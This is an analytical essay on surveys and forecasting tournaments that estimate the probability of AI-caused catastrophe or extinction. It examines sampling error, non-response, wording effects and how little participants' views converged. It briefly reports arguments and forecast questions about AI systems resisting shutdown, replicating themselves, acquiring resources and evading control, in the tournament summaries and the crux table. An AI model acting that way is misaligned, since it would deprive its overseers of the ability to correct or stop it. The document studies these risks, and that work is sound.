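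For catastrophe estimates, a report should add the mean with its margin of error, the share of people who answered exactly 0%, and the shares at or above several thresholds, such as 1, 5, 10 and 50%. A report that uses the geometric mean of odds should state what value replaced the zeros and give the result for at least one other value. When the same people answered both rounds, the most useful addition is a count of how many raised, lowered or kept their estimate. In the example's first two rounds, nobody raised their estimate, four people lowered it and six kept it the same.

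Researchers should also choose their main summary before they see the second round of answers. Otherwise they could pick whichever one shows the trend they expected.

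## How far the researcher surveys can be compared

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Researchers may have become less worried, but the drop could also be due to chance variation in who replied, a different mix of respondents, or a change in how the survey was run.

### Sampling error

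Luck is the easiest explanation to check. The standard error of a difference is roughly how far it would typically stray from its true value if someone repeated both surveys with fresh random samples. For 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, it is

√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 2,704) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

The ten-point fall is more than four times its standard error. If opinion had stayed the same, random sampling would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation. The true fall could plausibly be between 5.5 and 14.5 points, and most of that uncertainty comes from the smaller 2022 wave.

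The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment give much less precise estimates, because only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions in 2022. If about half of respondents answer 10% or more, the change in that share between waves has a standard error of over four percentage points on either version, so a fall of eight points could be due to sampling error.

### New venues, dropouts and added questions

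The calculation assumes that both waves sampled the same population in the same way, which is not quite true. In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI topics, and AI Impacts notes that researchers often rank them slightly lower.

Grace and colleagues report that researchers who published in the old and new venues held similar opinions, but the comparison in their appendix covers only when people expect AI to reach various milestones. The two groups' expected dates differed by about three months for high-level machine intelligence and by less than seven months for nearly every task. This is only indirect evidence about their views on catastrophe, because the two beliefs can change separately. Between these same two waves, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years while the median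 estimate for extremely bad outcomes did not change.

Still, the new authors would have to have answered very differently to explain the fall. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If they answered as the 2022 respondents had, only about 24% of the other participants could have given 10% or more, half the 2022 rate. Such a wide gap seems unlikely between communities that overlap so much, so the new venues probably explain at most a small part of the fall.

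Dropouts are a more serious problem. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. Of the 738 people who took part in 2022, 179 gave no answer to the long-run question. Grace's argument that dropouts can't have distorted the results relies on the 2023 completion rate, and it is much weaker for 2022. If everyone in 2022 was due to see the question, as in 2023, and only a quarter of the missing 179 would have answered 10% or more, the 2022 share giving such answers would have been about 42.5%. The fall would then shrink to 4.5 points, about the limit of what chance could produce. It would disappear only if as few as about 7% of the 179 would have answered 10% or more, which is hard to believe.

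The 2016 results also make 2022 look unusual. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 9% in the 2016 survey. The mean rose to 14% in 2022 and then returned to 9%. Either concern rose and fell again, or something about the 2022 survey produced more high answers.

The 2022 respondents do not seem to have been an unusually worried group, because their mean answers to the direct questions were within about a point of the 2023 means. The cause of the fall may therefore be specific to the long-run question. In 2023 the team added questions about scenarios such as misinformation and inequality, and a randomly chosen half of respondents saw these before the long-run question. Thinking about moderate harms might lead people to move probability from the extreme outcomes to the milder ones, which is the pattern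 in the 2023 answers. This explanation is speculative, but comparing the two halves would test it. It couldn't account for the whole fall unless the share had dropped by 20 points in the half that saw the scenarios first.

The fall is therefore a real difference between two sets of answers, but it is weak evidence that researchers became less worried.

### Who replies

The response rate to the team's surveys fell from about 22% in 2016 to 15% in 2023. These rates are fairly normal. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. The results could still be biased if people alarmed about AI are more likely to reply.

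Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she didn't respond to her invitation because she generally ignores strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people and people keen to be heard, and she objects that the team leaves out AI ethics conferences. Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions and declined, told the magazine that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many people reacted as he did, the results would overrepresent researchers who are worried about AI.

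Mitchell is right that senior researchers were less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues checked public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. People working in industry were also under-represented. But both groups gave much the same answers about catastrophe as everyone else. People in Asia responded somewhat less often than average, and researchers who took their first degree there gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so correcting for region would probably raise the estimates.

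Demographics can't show whether people with particular opinions avoided the survey. Grace's best evidence on this comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. They had discussed the subject a few times at most, so alarm about AI is unlikely to have led them to take part. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest.

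Grace also tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning that advanced AI could cause extinction. The initial response rate was 8–9% with every combination of logos. She cautions that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

This is a good reply to the objection that the 5% median came from respondents who were already very worried about AI, but it is a weaker defence of the other summary figures. If everyone with a particular interest in the subject gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, leaving them out would lower the 2023 share of respondents giving that answer from 38% to 31%.

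A milder bias could also affect the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Because 85% of the people contacted did not reply, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents would have done the same. A nine-point difference between people who answer a survey about the future of AI and people who don't is easy to imagine. The median might then be 2% or 3%, which would still be far from a consensus that the danger is negligible.

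A bias distorts comparisons over time mainly if it changes, since a constant one would affect both waves in much the same way. It may well have changed between 2022 and 2023. Newspapers and magazines reported the 2022 results widely, so more of the people contacted in October 2023 would have known what the survey was about. That could have attracted worried researchers or put off people who disliked the earlier coverage, and the response rates don't show which effect was stronger.

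A fair comparison requires repeating the question exactly, but respondents may still be judging different things, because the vagueness that Tim van Erven complained about leaves each of them to imagine how AI would cause extinction. Respondents in mid-2022 did so before ChatGPT existed. By late 2023 the same words may have brought different systems and disasters to mind.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

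A more specific question would reduce that ambiguity, but it can also produce higher estimates, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the broader event.

AI Impacts suggests that this may have been noise, since different people answered each version. The other explanation it offers is the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture, such as humans losing control of their machines.

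Different people answered each version, but that does not by itself explain the higher estimates for loss of control, because the team assigned the versions at random. A consistent researcher would give loss of control a probability no higher than that of the general event. If every researcher were consistent, the median and mean for loss of control could be higher only if chance had put more worried people in that group.

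Noise was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when there were so few answers that the difference between the two groups' shares answering 10% or more had a standard error of nearly six points. But in 2023, when 1,982 people answered one version or the other, the loss-of-control mean was again higher, by 3.2 points. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is plausible given how spread out they are, that gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so noise alone is unlikely to explain both years.

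Some respondents may also have misread the question and estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if humans lost control of AI, instead of the chance that both would happen. Someone who read it that way could easily give a higher figure without being inconsistent.

The change of wording was associated with a difference of three to five points in the mean. The long-run mean fell by five points between 2022 and 2023. Comparing answers to differently worded questions could therefore show a change as large as any in the series, even if nobody had changed their mind.

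### One-off surveys of researchers and other groups

The 2019 survey is the closest to the main series. Its median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 373 people answered that question, including some 2016 respondents whom the researchers had contacted again.

The new respondents were asked about a less capable technology than the one in the main series. Their question defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the main series, the machines have to be better at every task, which might reasonably seem more dangerous. People from the 2016 survey saw that original definition, and their overall outlook did not differ significantly from that of the new respondents.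 Only 84 people from the 2016 survey replied, so this is only weak evidence against the definition explaining the 2%.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the five outcomes into one score, in which "on balance good" counts as 1 and neutral as 0. The average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that chance could explain. AI Impacts' 2022 means give a score of about 0.3 on the same scale, if the extreme outcomes count as 2 and −2. Researchers' optimism therefore seems to have fallen between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT, though the different definition makes this less certain.

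Other surveys don't ask for probabilities. In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of them agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". This figure can't be meaningfully compared with the 38% in the 2023 researcher survey, because two people who both put the chance at 2% could disagree about whether that makes it plausible. In a 2023 Generation Lab survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic and 17% pessimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", which is even harder to translate into a probability.

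For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those contacted were NeurIPS authors, but the list also included about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections and participants in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so agreement with the first is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

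Field's results also depend heavily on who was in the sample. On a five-point scale, safety researchers rated the "overstated" statement 1.6 on average, and people in industry rated it 3.6. If a second survey reached more safety fellows, it would show rising concern even if nobody's opinion had changed.

According to Grace in the AI Impacts FAQ, the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) was 53% larger than the 2023 wave, which implies about 4,250 people, and had a response rate of 4%. She also says that the team did not clearly explain how it chose its population, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. Grace runs a competing survey, so she isn't a neutral judge, but a low response rate is a real weakness because a larger sample reduces sampling error without reducing non-response bias. Her comparison covers only the methods and gives no estimate of catastrophe to compare with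 the main series.

The most alarming recent figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026), which sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for the study. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

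*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused over $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is roughly one eight-hundredth of the toll in the 2022 forecasting tournament's definition, and a large enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. IDM presents the results alongside that tournament's figure of about 3% for AI extinction this century, but the events are too different for the gap between the numbers to be informative. The 18 probabilities also can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several of the risks.

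The highest estimate comes from the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event. The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a co-author of both the paper and the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. Respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their forecasts were conditional, unlike those of the researchers in 2023.

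Another question at the event suggests that the audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In other surveys, 70% of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. All three groups were given the same sentence, so the gaps must come from who answered and when.

### Which comparisons support a claim about change

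Showing that a group's estimate has changed requires asking similar people the same question at two dates. Few pairs of surveys meet that standard.

| Comparison | Question | Respondents | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run question, 2016 and 2022 | Same | New samples from the same two conferences | A rise in the mean, though many people dropped out in 2022 |
| Long-run question, 2022 and 2023 | Same, but half of the 2023 respondents saw new questions first | New samples, with four venues added | A fall in the mean and in the share at 10% or more, with an unclear cause |
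| Direct questions, 2022 and 2023 | Same | New samples, with four venues added | No very large change |
| Zhang and colleagues in 2019, and the 2016 or 2022 wave | Different definition of machine intelligence for most people | Mostly new samples from the same two conferences | Weak evidence of change |
| General and loss-of-control versions in the same year | Different | Random subsets of one sample | An effect of wording, not a change over time |
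| Harvard audience before and after the talk | Same | The same 89 people | Changes of mind during one evening |
| 2023 researchers and the Harvard audience | Adapted | Different populations | No claim about change |

The surveys by Michael, Field, O'Donovan and their colleagues, and the Delphi study, each give one result on their own question, so they can't show a trend unless someone repeats them.

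The Harvard event is the only entry in the table that tracks individuals' catastrophe estimates. After the event, 29 people gave a higher range than before, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Participants had just heard a case for alarm and may have felt some pressure to agree, so the results show how persuasive the event was, not how opinion has moved since 2023.

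Researchers have tried to track individuals within the main series too. Zhang and colleagues could match only 49 people to their 2016 forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. That group's forecast moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, while the forecast from fresh samples moved only two years, from 2058 to 2060. With so few people, the 14-year shift could be chance. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and asked them the same questions again, but its account of that wave includes no results for the matched group.

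## The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required far more time and thought than the researcher surveys. Participants typically spent dozens of hours forecasting, explaining their reasons and debating with people who disagreed, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023).

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It ended before ChatGPT's release, so its forecasts are a baseline for measuring later changes.

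### Stages and incentives

Karger, one of the organisers, describes the procedure in *#200*, a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Everyone forecast the main risks, including AI catastrophe and AI extinction, and a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. There were four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions online and could revise their forecasts.
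3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides tried to persuade each other.
4. Participants read the forecasts and arguments of other teams and made their last revisions.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is impractical, since nobody will know the answers for decades. The organisers instead set aside prize money for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. To reward persuasion, they also gave cash to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

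For later dates, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say, and the closest predictions scored highest. The idea is that predicting the answers of a careful, well-informed group requires working out what the evidence would lead it to believe. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both did better than people paid for neither. But that experiment used short-range questions, so it is limited evidence that the method works for 2100.

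Hadshar lists these incentives as an advantage over ordinary surveys, but they applied only indirectly to the best-known results. According to Karger, participants also gave their own beliefs on the long-range questions, with no payment for accuracy, and the report mainly uses these beliefs. The 2100 medians therefore depend on participants' honesty and effort, as survey answers do.

According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts, about 17 and 41 people, dropped out before the tournament ended.

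### The AI forecasts

The table gives each group's median at the end of the tournament, as reported by Hadshar. The experts are the AI specialists only.

| Outcome | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
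| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of AI catastrophe widened from about a third of a percentage point for 2030 to ten points for 2100. In relative terms it narrowed: the experts' median was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and less than six times for 2100. Karger suggests that the ratio matters more for calculating expected damage, and the difference in points matters more for a policy that aims to keep risk below some fixed level.

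Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Despite the superforecasters' low estimates, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers among the risks.

Hadshar's table has no confidence intervals, but the sample sizes give a rough idea of the precision. With 30 independent answers, a 95% interval for the median covers about the middle third of the group, from the tenth lowest answer to the tenth highest. With 88, it runs from about the 35th lowest to the 35th highest. The experts' medians are therefore much less certain than the superforecasters'.

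Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement discuss the published intervals for extinction from any cause. The upper end was about twice the lower end for superforecasters, and three to five times for the groups of experts. Intervals that wide for AI extinction would still leave a clear gap between 0.38% and 3%. The intervals cover uncertainty about each group's median, so a narrow one doesn't mean that individual forecasters were confident.

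The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth on reciprocal scoring, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. If this skill carries over to forecasting AI, the lower figures deserve more weight. But five experts is a very small sample, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Karger and colleagues also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk expected other people's long-range estimates to be higher than they were. That mistake would lower their scores even if they were right about AI.

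Before ChatGPT's release, the participants also forecast AI's progress and training costs. The median expert expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2050. The experts forecast that the most expensive AI training run by 2024 would cost about $65 million, and the superforecasters forecast $35 million. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, Karger said he expected both cost forecasts to prove too low. The 2022 medians, if used as a baseline for the institute's 2026 forecasts, therefore come from people who had probably underestimated how quickly AI investment would grow.

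### Estimates that assumed advanced AI

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. Another version assumed "transformative AI", meaning that world output in some year would be more than 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts:

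| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, tournament forecast for AI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 was more than four times as high when AGI was assumed, and the experts' was three times as high. The assumption probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the questions were also worded differently. In the tournament, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction. The later question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of "human extinction" and didn't say that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters' median in the tournament for extinction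 by 2100 from any cause was also 1%, so a superforecaster who took the later question literally could have given 1% without thinking that AGI made any difference.

A fourfold rise also looks too large given when the superforecasters expected advanced AI. Their median date was 2060. A forecaster who gives AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070 can at most double their estimate on learning that it will, because the original estimate already gave that outcome at least half the weight. The two definitions of advanced AI differed, which may explain some of the excess. Respondents may also have understood from the context that the question meant extinction caused by AI, so the true increase is hard to determine.

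Disagreement about when AGI will arrive does not seem to explain most of the gap between the groups. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption.

### How far the medians moved

Karger gives the first and last median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap between the groups shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio fell from 12 to about 8. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them.

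Whether this counts as convergence is partly a matter of judgement. The organisers' report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs", and in the peer-reviewed paper Karger and colleagues write that neither side materially changed the other's views. The experts' fall from 6% to 3% seems more than minimal, but the cause is hard to know. Karger says in the Rodriguez and Harris interview that the narrowing was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent. They were not, because teammates had been discussing them for months. He adds that news during the tournament, including more attention to AI safety, could also have made the experts less worried.

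Dropout makes the change in the medians harder to interpret. Although many people left, the final medians include 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts and 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so the organisers presumably counted each person's last forecast. If so, the fall is unlikely to come from a change in who was counted. But people who left couldn't revise their forecasts, so the medians may understate how much a full group would have moved. Karger thinks most of those who left wouldn't have changed their minds much, but this is difficult to check.

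### Why the two sides stayed apart

Recruitment explains part of the initial gap between the two groups. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the largest threats to humanity. Many of the experts had therefore probably heard the case for AI risk before the tournament, and some had accepted it. The 42% covers all 80 experts, though, and the share among the AI specialists could be different.

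Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample and somewhat young, but he also points to selection in the other direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong, so those who did join could be more worried than superforecasters in general.

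General pessimism among experts can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. They could base those estimates on a long historical record, whereas for AI they had to choose their own starting point.

In the teams' written summaries, which Hadshar reviews, sceptics argued that AI progress might need new breakthroughs and that earlier predictions of advanced AI had failed. They also thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. The worried side replied that recent progress had outrun predictions, and that people would hand AI control of critical systems because it was so much more efficient. They added that an AI system might resist being shut down and might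 need to succeed only once.

After four months of discussion, the groups still disagreed on many of these points. They also disagreed sharply about how advanced AI would affect the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests to Karger that they held a broader belief about how fragile the world is. Evidence about AI alone might not change such a belief.

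Karger found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third made similar short-range forecasts. The institute later scored those forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those people sincerely expected progress to accelerate. Karger says in the interview that the early part of an exponential rise is hard to tell from a flat line.

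Participants often blame the format. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback. By then he had forgotten the details. He describes his teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubts that he has ever changed his mind in a comment thread where people reply days apart, and wishes he could have set up calls. A third wonders whether strong team identities made people stubborn.

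Participants on both sides complained about the other side's knowledge. One found that superforecasters dismissed recent AI progress as hype, and another thought that most of the worried camp had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to write about their experience, so they don't show how common such problems were. But Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, also says their quality was very uneven. In one exchange, an expert based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, a superforecaster replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion, and they got no further.

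Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. The tournament had 59 questions, so even diligent participants had limited time for AI. This could plausibly explain why so few people changed their minds, but the 2023 adversarial collaboration also produced little convergence, even though it gave a smaller group much longer to discuss AI alone.

### What happened when the public saw other rare events

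The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. The AI figure fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger wondered whether the organisers had learned anything from the tournament that they couldn't have learned from a quick online poll.

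He tells Rodriguez and Harris that the institute then went back to these people, showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their known probabilities, and asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. Their median estimate fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, and from 2% to about 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. Grace and colleagues cite this experiment when discussing the wording of their own survey.

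The format and the examples changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. One commenter on the announcement argues that people associate odds with very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages with everyday uncertainty. Another expects the examples to have had the larger effect. A follow-up by the institute partly supports the second view. When the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still listed. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, so 1 in 15 million is not obviously a better measure of their beliefs than 5%.

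Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Deaths from stings happen often enough for statisticians to count them, but no similar data exist for checking an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI.

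By September 2024 the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expects a smaller effect for them, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but the public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of about 600,000. Even a factor a thousand times smaller, about 600, would be far larger than the eightfold gap between the tournament's two groups.

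## What happened when tournament forecasters argued again and were scored

In April and May 2023, soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration between AI sceptics and worried experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks the two sides' risk estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100.

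### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In the tournament, the eleven sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the other side, the organisers wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, and began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read background material on the case for AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

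| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. One of those three cut their estimate from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so there was no clear shift in either direction.

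Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Each side may have been treating a different outcome as the default and asking the other to prove an exception.

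### What the definition leaves out

The project defined existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. If AI systems killed 90% of people and ruled the rest forever, that would not count as long as the population and the economy stayed above those levels, even if machines ran the economy.

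Many people worried about AI would call that an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The definition also affected the trend, because one of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and so may not have become less worried.

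Forecasters also estimated the probability of a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The ratio was about 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was larger. The sceptics' doubts about AI killing the last survivors explain part of the disagreement, but far from all of it.

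### Events that would change each side's mind

The main task was to find cruxes, meaning events that would probably be settled by 2030 and would be most informative about the risk by 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The table gives each group's median for six of the events.

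| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
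| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software by itself | 10% | 30% / 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| US law requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

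The medians in a row can come from different people, so they aren't always arithmetically consistent, but they show that each group would learn most from a change of opinion on its own side. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would become less worried. The median sceptic would give the alignment researchers' views no weight.

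The evaluation question did the most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, put existential catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, narrowing it to 19.2 points. Yael put the chance of this discovery at 31.5% and Blake put it at 15%, which the organisers combined into 22.2% using the geometric mean of odds.

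The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48, apparently because the organisers calculated a 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the original gap. By either figure, the best crux would remove only about one point of disagreement, mainly by reassuring Yael if nothing alarming happened by 2030.

People with very low estimates can't expect to be persuaded of much higher ones. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of moving above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. A surprise could still change that person's estimate a great deal, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the abilities in the first row.

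### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI lowering average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| At least one bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
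| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

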